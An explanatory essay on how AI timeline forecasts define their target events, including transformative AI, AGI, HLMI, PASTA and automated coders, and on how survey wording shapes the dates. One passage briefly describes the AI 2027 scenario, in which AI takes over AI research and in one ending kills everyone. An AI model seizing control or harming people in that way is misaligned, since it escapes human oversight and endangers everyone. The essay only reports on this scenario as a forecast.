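# Definitions of AI timelines: transformative AI, the point of no return and the biological anchors forecast

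## What an AI timeline is and why the choice of event matters

An AI timeline is a forecast of when some event in the development of artificial intelligence will happen. Foundations, governments and researchers use these forecasts to decide what to work on and how soon the work must produce results. Forecasters do not agree on which event to forecast. Many choose artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no settled definition. Others choose transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A few choose a much narrower event, such as the point when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones.

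People often quote a timeline as a single year, but that year should summarize a probability distribution, which divides 100% of the probability among all the dates on which the event might happen and the possibility that it never does. A well-known example is Ajeya Cotra's long 2020 draft report, "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors" (Bio Anchors). Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the report's result as a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

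### How to read the numbers

These figures are cumulative, so the 50% by 2052 includes the 10% by 2031. They imply a 40% chance that TAI arrives between 2031 and 2052, nearly 30% for the rest of the century, and a little over 20% for later or never. The median year is 2052, which means TAI is as likely to arrive by then as it is to arrive later or never. This is a weaker claim than "TAI will arrive in 2052", because 40% spread over 21 years averages about 2% a year, which makes any single year unlikely, including 2052.

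In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord shows how much a median leaves out. His example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting powerful AI early. The event Kokotajlo forecasts is an AI system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In spring 2026 his distribution peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that the event would come by then. His median was 2030, four years away, with a 10% chance that the event was less than a year away and a 10% chance that it was more than 25 years away. Most people who hear "four years" will take it to mean three to five, a much narrower range than Kokotajlo's. Ord's own median, for a somewhat different event, is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He suspects that much of the disagreement over short and long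 timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. Under a single distribution, it can be true both that the world could change within a few years and that the change will more likely take ten or twenty.

Some medians also depend on a condition that is easy to overlook. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median answer from a panel of AI experts was an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming that it would, their median answers were 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 removes the condition and lowers these to 20%, 40% and 60%, which puts the unconditional median around 2057. This is rough, because it treats the panel's median answers as if one person had given them all. Cotra's median of 2052 is already unconditional, so it isn't directly comparable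 with the panel's 2050. Epoch AI's 2023 review of timelines lists the Bio Anchors probabilities as 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. If Cotra had assumed arrival before 2100, as the panel did, her median would have been about 2046.

### The same beliefs, different dates

The larger source of confusion is which event a forecast refers to. Suppose two forecasters, Ada and Ben, hold exactly the same beliefs about the future. Both expect that in 2032 AI will be able to do any job that a person can do from a laptop. Both expect robots cheap and deft enough to replace the last plumbers and nurses in 2058. A journalist asks them when "human-level AI" will arrive. Ada has office work in mind and answers 2032. Ben takes the phrase to cover every task, including physical ones, and answers 2058. Their answers are 26 years apart, even though they agree about what will happen and when. Averaging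 the two answers gives 2045, a year in which neither of them expects either event.

Agreement can mislead in the same way. If both had said 2040 about their own events, the journalist would have reported a consensus, even though Ben's forecast would have been far bolder.

Disputes about timelines mix differences of definition with differences of belief, and writing out each event helps to separate them. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Kokotajlo's event requires more skill, at the level of top experts, yet he expects it about twenty years sooner. A lower skill requirement therefore cannot explain his earlier date. The institute's event also requires the cap on cost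 and a majority of the panel agreeing that AGI exists, but these conditions would have to cause a very long delay to close the gap. Most of the gap looks like disagreement about AI itself. Epoch AI's reviewers could not separate the two kinds of difference when they averaged ten forecasts, and they warned readers to treat the averages with extra caution because the forecasts did not all define the event the same way.

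### What makes an event worth forecasting

In *Operationalizing timelines* (2023), a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Zach Stein-Perlman proposes criteria for choosing an event, though he says the matter is messy and he has no answers. He thinks the event should track something people care about and be easy to forecast. More tentatively, he adds that it should be simple or concrete and should depend only on the AI's characteristics and capabilities, not on other facts about the world.

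The same AI system might transform an economy that adopts it freely and barely affect one that bans it. A forecaster who chooses an economic effect as the event must therefore forecast laws, investment and public opinion as well as AI. Forecasting methods suit particular events, as Stein-Perlman points out, so the choice of method partly determines the choice of event. Estimates of the brain's computing power bear most directly on when AI will have humanlike capabilities, while models of economic growth give dates for changes in growth.

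The tests conflict. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate, or 80% in a stricter version. This measure is concrete, depends mostly on the AI alone, and lets forecasters check their predictions quickly. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey in April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. But nobody can infer from a horizon of eight hours, or eighty, what will have happened to jobs or to human control over AI. The events that people care about most are vaguer. Stein-Perlman complains that he does not know what a transition comparable to the industrial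 revolution looks like, and that some of the clearer definitions describe a stage that comes after the things that deserve attention.

Ord accepts that the concepts are vague but defends their use. He compares forecasters to hikers who see a mountain rising into cloud. From the valley, "inside the cloud" is clear enough for them to know to bring ropes, though once they are in the mist they can't say at which step they entered it. When a commenter on the forum version of the essay asked for measurable milestones, the reply was that no crisp definition would serve the same purpose, which is to learn by when one's work on AI must have had its effect. This seems right for planning from a distance. It is less helpful in 2026, when, as Ord says, the air is already misty. In February, an article in *Nature* argued that existing AI should count as AGI. An ambiguity of a few years matters little in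 a forecast of an event forty years away, but it makes the forecast nearly useless if the event is four years away.

Stein-Perlman passes on a suggestion from the researcher Michael Aird that, for some decisions, knowing when various earlier levels of capability will arrive, in what order, and how far apart would be more useful than knowing when a single threshold will be reached.

### What a question about timelines must settle

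Even a well-chosen event leaves room for misunderstanding. Stein-Perlman lists four points that anyone running a survey of specialists should make clear.

- **Whether the event happens or becomes feasible.** A society might be able to build a system and decide not to, or build it and leave it unused for years.
- **Whether to assume that no catastrophe comes first.** Suppose a forecaster gives 45% to AGI by 2050 and 10% to a disaster that ends AI development before then. Told to assume no disaster, the same person should answer 50%, which is 45 divided by 90.
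- **Whether to assume that nobody slows AI down** out of concern for safety.
- **Whether the answer is the forecaster's own impression or an all-things-considered view.** The former is where a person's own reasoning leads. The latter also gives weight to what other informed people think.

Specialists can also be unclear about these points. The AI Futures Project, the research group that Kokotajlo directs, regularly forecasts AI milestones. In a mid-2026 update, its forecasters conceded that they had not been clear about whether they were forecasting what will actually happen or what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible. Their supplementary materials implied that they had allowed for slowdowns, but some of them had explicitly assumed that there would be none. They now forecast the fastest technically feasible progress. Their dates are therefore earlier than they would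 be if the forecast allowed for government intervention, which matters when comparing them with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050.

The same update illustrates the difference between an impression and a considered view. Kokotajlo estimated how quickly AI's speed-up of programmers was growing. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the speed-up was doubling about every three and a half months, but he used five months, partly in deference to colleagues who felt that growth was slower. Such deference is reasonable for one's own planning, but if every respondent to a survey defers to the same few people, the average counts those people's opinions many times over and looks like independent agreement.

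### Some terms from computing

Bio Anchors derives its date from a quantity of computation. The AI systems it considers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has about 10^11 (a hundred billion) parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model large amounts of data and gradually adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Running the model means using it after training, which takes far less computation. Alexander estimates that training GPT-3 on the kind of computer that runs it would have taken tens to hundreds of years.

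Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A brain or a computer has a speed in FLOP/s, while a training run has a total in FLOP. According to a summary by the law blog Inside Privacy, the International AI Safety Report 2026 estimates that the largest training runs passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. A supercomputer working at 10^17 FLOP/s would need 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, to do that much computation, so companies train models on enormous numbers of chips at once.

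An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 10^26 is two orders of magnitude more than 10^24. Scaling laws, which are fitted to past training runs, relate a model's performance to its size, the amount of training data and the computation used to train it. A forecaster can use them to estimate what it would take to train a model far larger than any yet built, provided that the pattern continues to hold.

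### Who made the forecasts, and for what

Cotra studied electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley. She wrote Bio Anchors as a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that asked her for the report to guide its spending. Alexander described Open Philanthropy in 2022 as having $20 billion and probably most of the money in AI safety. When Cotra posted the report for comment, in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she cautioned that many of the estimates were still changing and that the conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's view. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and Cotra now works at METR on the risk that people lose control of advanced AI.

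Open Philanthropy's spending decision depended more on the chance of TAI arriving early than on the median forecast. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), Cotra explained that the foundation wanted to know whether there was a plausible case for TAI within 10 to 20 years. Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, had written in 2016 that the chance of TAI within two decades was at least 10%. If that held up, the foundation would move money towards AI risk and could target it, since it could guess which institutions would build the technology and perhaps even which designs they would use. If Cotra had found no plausible way for TAI to arrive within 30 years, the foundation would have cared more about slow and general work, such as programmes for high-school students or talking to people whose children might become AI researchers.

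Kokotajlo left a doctorate in philosophy to work at two research groups, AI Impacts and then the Center on Long-Term Risk, before joining OpenAI. He has said he quit OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He keeps revising his forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for when AI could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid 2028. He has also argued that, for people who want to reduce the risks of AI, it is more useful to forecast the point of no return, when they lose most of the influence they now have, than to forecast transformative AI.

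## Definitions by effect on the world

"Transformative AI" (TAI) began as an Open Philanthropy term. Karnofsky (2016) introduced it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, as the foundation prepared to make AI risk a major priority. The foundation judges a cause partly by how many people it affects and how deeply, so he started from the largest changes in history and asked whether AI could match them. He defined TAI roughly as AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural ...".

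He admitted that this leaves a lot to judgment, and added a more detailed definition that AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

- AI could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, for about what it costs to employ people.
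- An AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself become the main driver of such a transition.

The condition about jobs depends only on what AI can do and at what price. The conditions about science and about surveillance or weapons also depend on how history turns out, so nobody could confirm them until long afterwards.

Fixing the condition about jobs to the year 2016 keeps "most jobs" from shifting to whatever machines cannot yet do. In a footnote to *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra points out that technology has already automated most of the labour people did in 1500, which was mainly farming, and that past waves of automation had little or no long-term effect on the share of people who are employable, since people moved to other work. AI could therefore meet the condition while nearly everyone still had a job.

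Karnofsky noted that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, though he thought AI that met the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one too. He used the detailed one for his predictions, including his estimate of a 10% chance of TAI within 20 years, which Cotra later set out to check.

### From revolutions to growth rates

Readers tended to think "transformative AI" meant a smaller change than Open Philanthropy intended. Luke Muehlhauser attributed this partly to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much more modest change, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019). He charted six measures of human wellbeing and power across recorded history. The change after the original industrial revolution is far larger than any other on the chart, including those from the Black Death, the two world wars and the later "industrial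 revolutions" that the phrase implies.

Cotra replaced the historical comparison with a number. In Bio Anchors, TAI is software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, assuming people use it wherever it would be profitable. In her AXRP interview with Filan, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said that the world economy now doubles about every 25 years and that with TAI it would double every two and a half. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), another Open Philanthropy report, describes Cotra's TAI as AI that makes gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, grow by about 20 to 30% a year. Davidson took current growth to be about 3%.

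An economy growing at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which gives:

| Growth of GWP per year | Years to double | Size after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (recent growth) | 23.4 | 1.3 |
| 20% (Davidson's lower figure) | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 30% (Davidson's upper figure) | 2.6 | 13.8 |
| 32% (Cotra's doubling time) | 2.5 | 16 |

The wordings differ slightly. Davidson's 20% is only about seven times the recent growth rate. After a decade, an economy growing at Cotra's rate would be more than two and a half times the size of one growing at 20%.

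The factor of ten has some precedent. In the historical estimates that Davidson uses, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. A rise to 30% would be another tenfold increase, though the earlier ones took about 6,400 and 500 years. Davidson questions how reliable the pre-modern figures are.

Davidson also explains how AI could cause such a step. Until about 1880, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again, so growth kept accelerating. Then richer societies began having fewer children, which broke the loop. Since about 1900, income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year. If AI could replace people in both production and research, extra output could pay for more AI instead of more people, and the loop would start again. Davidson concludes that growth above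 30% a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too.

Defining TAI by growth makes economic forecasts evidence about AI timelines. Davidson observes that if economists had strong reasons to expect 3% growth until 2100, those reasons would rule out TAI this century, which Cotra considered about 80% likely. In the most thorough survey he could find, every expert was at least 90% sure that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. He doubts that this is strong evidence against TAI this century, because the respondents were not specialists in such long forecasts, and the survey did not mention advanced AI or the long-run acceleration of growth and included no questions about unlikely extremes. A low average is also compatible with a late burst of rapid growth, since 75 years at 2% followed by five years at 30% average only about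 3.6%.

The change of definition also means that Cotra's forecast does not directly test Karnofsky's. Suppose AI takes over half of all work, and everything people buy needs both halves in fixed proportion. Moving all the workers to the remaining half would double output once, and growth would then slow again. AI would have met Karnofsky's condition about jobs without causing output to double anything like every two and a half years. It is an open question how realistic this scenario is. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson measured AI progress starting from systems that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. He rejected 50% as a starting point because AI might already have a roughly transformative effect by then.

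Some economists use the same term without making faster growth part of its definition. *Hardware and software* (2024), a paper on the sources of economic growth, predicts that transformative AI will fully automate production and speed up growth by an order of magnitude. That prediction could turn out false, whereas Cotra's definition counts an AI as TAI only if it would speed up growth tenfold, which leaves open whether anyone will build it.

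### Grades of transformation

People use the word "transformative" for a wide range of changes, as when consultants apply it to software that changes how banks work. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, sort this range into levels. All the levels involve practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources available to it. Irreversibility alone would include trivial cases, such as their example of the QWERTY keyboard, which was patented in 1878 and has survived despite a common view that better layouts exist. They therefore add two dimensions: how many areas of life a change affects and how extreme it is.

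Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change a single domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI could irreversibly change most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and rising productivity across the economy would be a sign of it. Radically transformative AI could sharply change the measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

Karnofsky's TAI corresponds to their "radically transformative AI", while their "transformative AI" requires much less impact. Someone who expects AI to matter as much as electricity by 2035, but no more, could forecast "TAI by 2035" by their definition and "no TAI by 2035" by his.

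Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, like Karnofsky, object to defining AI milestones by resemblance to humans. They argue that terms such as "human-level AI" are poorly defined and may not pick out what matters most for society. A planner who waits for a humanlike machine could miss several kinds of major change. Widespread surveillance or swarms of armed drones might permanently change policing or war using AI that already existed when they wrote. Many separate AI services might together take over most jobs without any one of them matching a person. Karnofsky gives the example of AI that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, which might speed up science enormously while lacking many human abilities.

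These are good reasons not to require human-likeness, but a definition without that requirement is harder to test. Researchers can already compare a system with human workers, but they can't run a test for irreversible social change. The highest level is also still vague. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone complain that earlier authors never made clear what would be "comparable to the industrial revolution", yet their own highest level requires radical changes equivalent to those of the agricultural or industrial revolutions. They do clearly separate that level from the level of electricity.

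They also define every level by AI's potential for impact, because nobody can be sure in advance how a given system will affect society. This lets a forecaster classify a system before its effects arrive, but raises the question of how soon those effects must follow.

### When does AI "precipitate" a transition?

Stein-Perlman illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical case in which AI would take ten years to bring about a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution if it stopped improving in 2025, but only one year if it stopped improving in 2026.

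If AI keeps improving, the 2026 systems precipitate the transition, which comes in 2027. But the 2025 systems were also capable of precipitating it, and would have done so by 2035 without the 2026 systems. Looking back, forecasters who agree on all these facts could still date TAI differently. One could choose 2025, when AI was first good enough to cause the transition eventually. Another could choose 2026, when the AI that did cause it appeared, and a third could choose 2027, when the transition happened.

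Stein-Perlman thinks that if the 2025 systems count as TAI, the term misses what people care about. In his example, the jump from ten years to one, which comes after 2025, leaves society almost no time to react. He also notes that some forecasters think existing AI would eventually transform the world, but later AI will do it faster. On a generous reading of "precipitates", those forecasters believe TAI is already here.

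The three dates are close together in this example, but they could be decades apart if AI improved slowly and the economy took decades to reorganize around it. Open Philanthropy's forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 allowed for a gap between the dates. Muehlhauser explains in a footnote that the foundation did not necessarily expect an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution to have happened by then, but thought there was a decent chance that such an impact would be more or less locked in. Ordinary growth figures for 2036 would therefore not refute the forecast.

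Cotra offered a partial solution in her interview with AXRP. She described a transformative model as one that, if dropped into today's world, would double the economy within a couple of years, with growth still accelerating after that. Under this time limit, the 2026 systems in Stein-Perlman's example would probably pass, and the 2025 systems would fail because they are too slow. The answer still depends on the world the model is dropped into, since the same software would spread faster in a world that already had plenty of chips, robots and firms used to working with AI.

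### Actual and conditional effects

Dropping a model into today's world is a thought experiment, as is Cotra's assumption that people use the software wherever it is profitable. Both describe a conditional effect, what AI would do in specified circumstances. Davidson's wording, that AI "drives" GWP to grow by 20 to 30% a year, most naturally describes an actual effect. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Cotra again used conditional language, describing systems "capable of causing" a tenfold acceleration.

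Suppose that in 2040 a company finishes software that would raise economic growth to 30% if firms were free to adopt it. Governments restrict it until 2055, and growth stays near 3% until then. TAI arrives in 2040 under Cotra's definition and in 2055 under Davidson's wording.

The conditional version leaves most political factors out of the forecast, which suits a method like Bio Anchors that bases its forecast on the cost of computation. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a separate "unconditional view" that includes them. Its author expects regulation to cause substantial delay. After allowing for this, other delays and errors in the model, the author puts the median for TAI 20 to 30 years away, with a long tail beyond.

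But even under this condition, whether a use of AI is profitable still depends on wages, taxes and liability law. If a hospital must pay a doctor to check every diagnosis an AI makes, the AI may not save the hospital any money. If one forecaster assumes there are no such rules and another counts them as part of what makes a use unprofitable, they would give different dates for the same software.

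Forecasters must also predict how the economy would respond, and their predictions differ widely. In 2026 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published an interview with Cotra that opens with a discussion of a "1,000-fold disagreement" about AI's effect on economic growth. Two people who expect the same systems in 2035 could still disagree about whether TAI will have arrived, because one expects those systems to transform growth and the other expects them to barely change it.

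AI's actual effects show up in statistics, but only after a delay. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of 101 definitions for advanced AI, warns that people may be able to judge whether AI is "transformative" only in retrospect, once it has spread through the economy. The review considers such terms useful for studying AI's effects on society, partly because they invite comparison with earlier technologies, but less suitable for regulation, because a law has to identify the systems it covers in advance. The effect that software would have if everyone adopted it could in principle be identified earlier, but nobody can observe that hypothetical effect.

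### Is the term too vague to forecast?

In a later series of posts on AI, Karnofsky gave TAI a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He described TAI more loosely in these posts, as AI powerful enough to bring about a new, qualitatively different future. He mainly had in mind PASTA, his term for AI that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the term TAI was too vague for anyone to say whether such a forecast had come true.

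The commenter's main example was the computer age. The world economy almost tripled during the industrial revolution, from about 1760 to 1840. It grew about thirtyfold from 1940 to 2020, a period in which the Soviet Union fell and China rose. Software was essential to much of that growth, so perhaps existing software has already precipitated a comparable transition.

This is a fair objection to the comparison with the industrial revolution, but it weakens the growth definition less. The commenter's figures imply average growth of about 1.4% a year in the earlier period and a little over 4% in the later one. In the estimates Davidson uses, growth had already passed 3% shortly after 1900, before electronic computers existed. Growth was fast in the computer age but did not accelerate tenfold, so the software of that period does not meet Cotra's definition.

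The commenter also objected to the growth definition because growth has many causes, and it might be impossible to say whether software caused an acceleration or was one of several necessary ingredients. The commenter added that AI could change the world profoundly, for better or worse, without changing growth much.

Karnofsky agreed that TAI is not as well defined as it ideally would be and that he could not just ask superforecasters, people with exceptional records of forecasting questions that have clear answers, to predict it. But he thought the term pointed at something important and had not seen a better way to do that. He liked the definition in Bio Anchors, which has a footnote allowing that AI could be transformative without GDP literally behaving as described, and thought most people could get a good idea of what it meant.

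The commenter was not persuaded, and asked why a concept unsuitable for forecasts that anyone can check would be suitable for forecasting a single year for TAI's arrival. In the commenter's view, authors who use the concept should at least say at the start that nobody will be able to determine clearly whether the forecast was right.

That request seems reasonable, and the footnote Karnofsky praised makes it more pressing, because an exception for AI that is transformative without producing the growth gives up much of the precision that the growth figure added. If AI in 2036 could do most of the work that people did for pay in 2016, at a similar cost, but strict laws limited its use and GWP was growing by 6% a year, this would satisfy Karnofsky's detailed definition from 2016 but not Davidson's wording. Deciding whether it satisfied Cotra's definition would require an argument about how fast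 the economy would have grown without the laws.

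## Definitions by what AI can do

Forecasters who define an event by what AI can do do not have to predict laws or how the economy will respond. They do have to specify what work AI must do, how well, at what cost and compared with whom. The vaguer a definition is on these points, the harder it is to tell whether the event has happened, and the most widely quoted definition is among the vaguest.

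### OpenAI's definition of AGI

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It is unclear whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages, and whether "humans" means average workers or the best ones. If the work includes physical jobs such as nursing and bricklaying, no software can qualify without robots. METR's definition resolves some of these ambiguities by covering the vast majority of non-physical work, done at an expert level and including complex projects that last months.

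For several years, a lot of money depended on how OpenAI's definition would be applied, because its agreement with Microsoft said that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the companies tried to specify when that would happen. According to press reports from December 2024, they had agreed that AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to earn the maximum profit its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. In October 2025, they announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026, they made the payments between them independent of OpenAI's technical progress, and Willison takes this to be the end of the clause.

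The profit test was fairly concrete, but it measured profit rather than ability. A narrow system that kept inventing best-selling drugs could pass it, while a system able to do every office job could fail if competition drove its price down to its running costs. A panel of experts avoids this problem, but its members would still have to decide what "most economically valuable work" means.

### Every task or every job

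Researchers at AI Impacts have surveyed AI specialists about a stricter milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The researchers tell respondents to ignore work in which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

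HLMI has not arrived if people still do even one task better or more cheaply, perhaps restoring old violins, so confirming its arrival would mean checking every kind of work for exceptions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses the same initials for a lower threshold, "human-level machine intelligence", which is reached when machines collectively do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019.

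The AI Impacts surveys also cover full automation of labour, the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, with the same instructions about juries and feasibility. Researchers consistently gave full automation a much later date than HLMI. Yet an occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should arrive no later than HLMI.

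*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest of the surveys. In October 2023 the researchers invited people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before to take part for $50. They received 2,778 responses, 15% of the working addresses. They randomly assigned respondents to questions and got 1,714 answers on HLMI and 774 on full automation. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The medians below are the years in which the average curve reaches 50%.

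| Survey | Responses to the whole survey | Median for HLMI | Median for full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap first appeared in the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes it. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents also had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and to name a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about real jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Some respondents may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations,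 or may have taken "full automation" to mean that employers had actually replaced everyone, although they were instructed otherwise.

The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and their median was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead, and their median was 34 years away.

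In the 2025 journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add an estimate that depends on neither "tasks" nor "occupations". They asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it, and projected that pace forward. The median projection was 19 years to human level, much closer to the 24 for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This gives some support to the earlier HLMI date, though the projection assumes steady progress and covers one field at a time. Similar researchers answering nearly the same question gave medians about seventy years apart, which a reader who saw only one of them would not know.

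These surveys are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, respondents' median estimate was that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution that an internal model had generated to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. When the 2023 respondents named jobs likely to be among the last that machines could fully take over, they named jobs in computing and mathematics more often than jobs in any other category. AI companies have since made programming one of the first jobs they are trying to automate.

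### The 2026 expert panel

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year they expect this if it happens. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the "economically useful non-physical tasks" in every primarily non-physical occupation, across all sectors. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

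The superforecasters' median answers were close to the experts': the same 80% chance before 2100 and, if it happens, 2047 instead of 2050.

A majority vote of the panel gives the question a clear answer, but it means respondents are forecasting the panel's judgment rather than the system's arrival. Someone who expects such a system in 2040, and expects colleagues to take five years to accept it, should answer 2045. In an earlier round, the institute corrected *Introducing LEAP*, its post launching the panel, after critics pointed out that a forecast of what panelists will say is not the probability of the event itself. A footnote to the 2026 results also describes AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

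The panel's event is much easier than HLMI. It leaves out physical work, allows AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks and lets it cost five times as much as a person. A forecaster with consistent beliefs should usually give it the earlier date, yet the experts' 2050 is three years later than the researchers' 2047 for HLMI. The experts also answered two and a half years later, after more rapid progress. The requirements that the system be on sale and that the panel agree could explain some of this difference. The respondents also differ, since the institute's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. The surveys show little about how long it would take to get from the easier event to the harder one.

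### Automating research and automating code

Holden Karnofsky's PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", covers only the work needed to speed up science and technology, so it could exist while people still did other jobs, such as cutting hair and running restaurants. Applying this definition does not require waiting to see which technology people eventually credit with transforming the world, unlike the part of Karnofsky's 2016 definition that concerned science.

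The most direct evidence for PASTA would be research that moved faster than before without any human work. A laboratory in which AI plans every experiment and technicians carry them out is harder to classify. Its research might go ten times as fast, but AI would not have automated all the human activities involved. Forecasters who care about the speed of discovery might count it as PASTA, while those who follow the definition's wording would not.

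Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose a still narrower event, the arrival of a superhuman coder, for AI 2027, their April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and, in one ending, kills everyone. A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. A company could test for this by giving the same assignments to the system and to its best engineers, although the test would be slow and expensive if the assignments took months.

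Their group, the AI Futures Project, now forecasts a slightly weaker milestone, the automated coder. It arrives when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates the date partly from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI doubles their speed today, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, from mid-2026 to spring 2028.

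No company is likely to face the choice in the definition, so the best available check is the speed-up, which is hard to measure. A METR study found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, though METR thinks these figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 4 times as fast. If Kokotajlo's other estimates stay the same, an automated coder would arrive in 13 months with a starting speed-up of 4, or in 33 months with a starting speed-up of 1.2.

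Press coverage has made these forecasts look less stable than they were. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group had moved its forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. But the authors had called 2027 their most likely year, and some of them had longer timelines. Kokotajlo said they already expected it later than 2027 when they published the scenario, and now expected it a bit later still.

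### Does AGI already exist?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the age of AGI. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, a reporter asked whether this was an official announcement that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a concept of mission or spirit. In another interview he said that he personally thought "we're there". Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived. As the AGI Society observes, neither man gave a definition or a test. TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reports that OpenAI executives said they were 80% of the way to AGI and expected to have an internal AGI system by the end of 2026.

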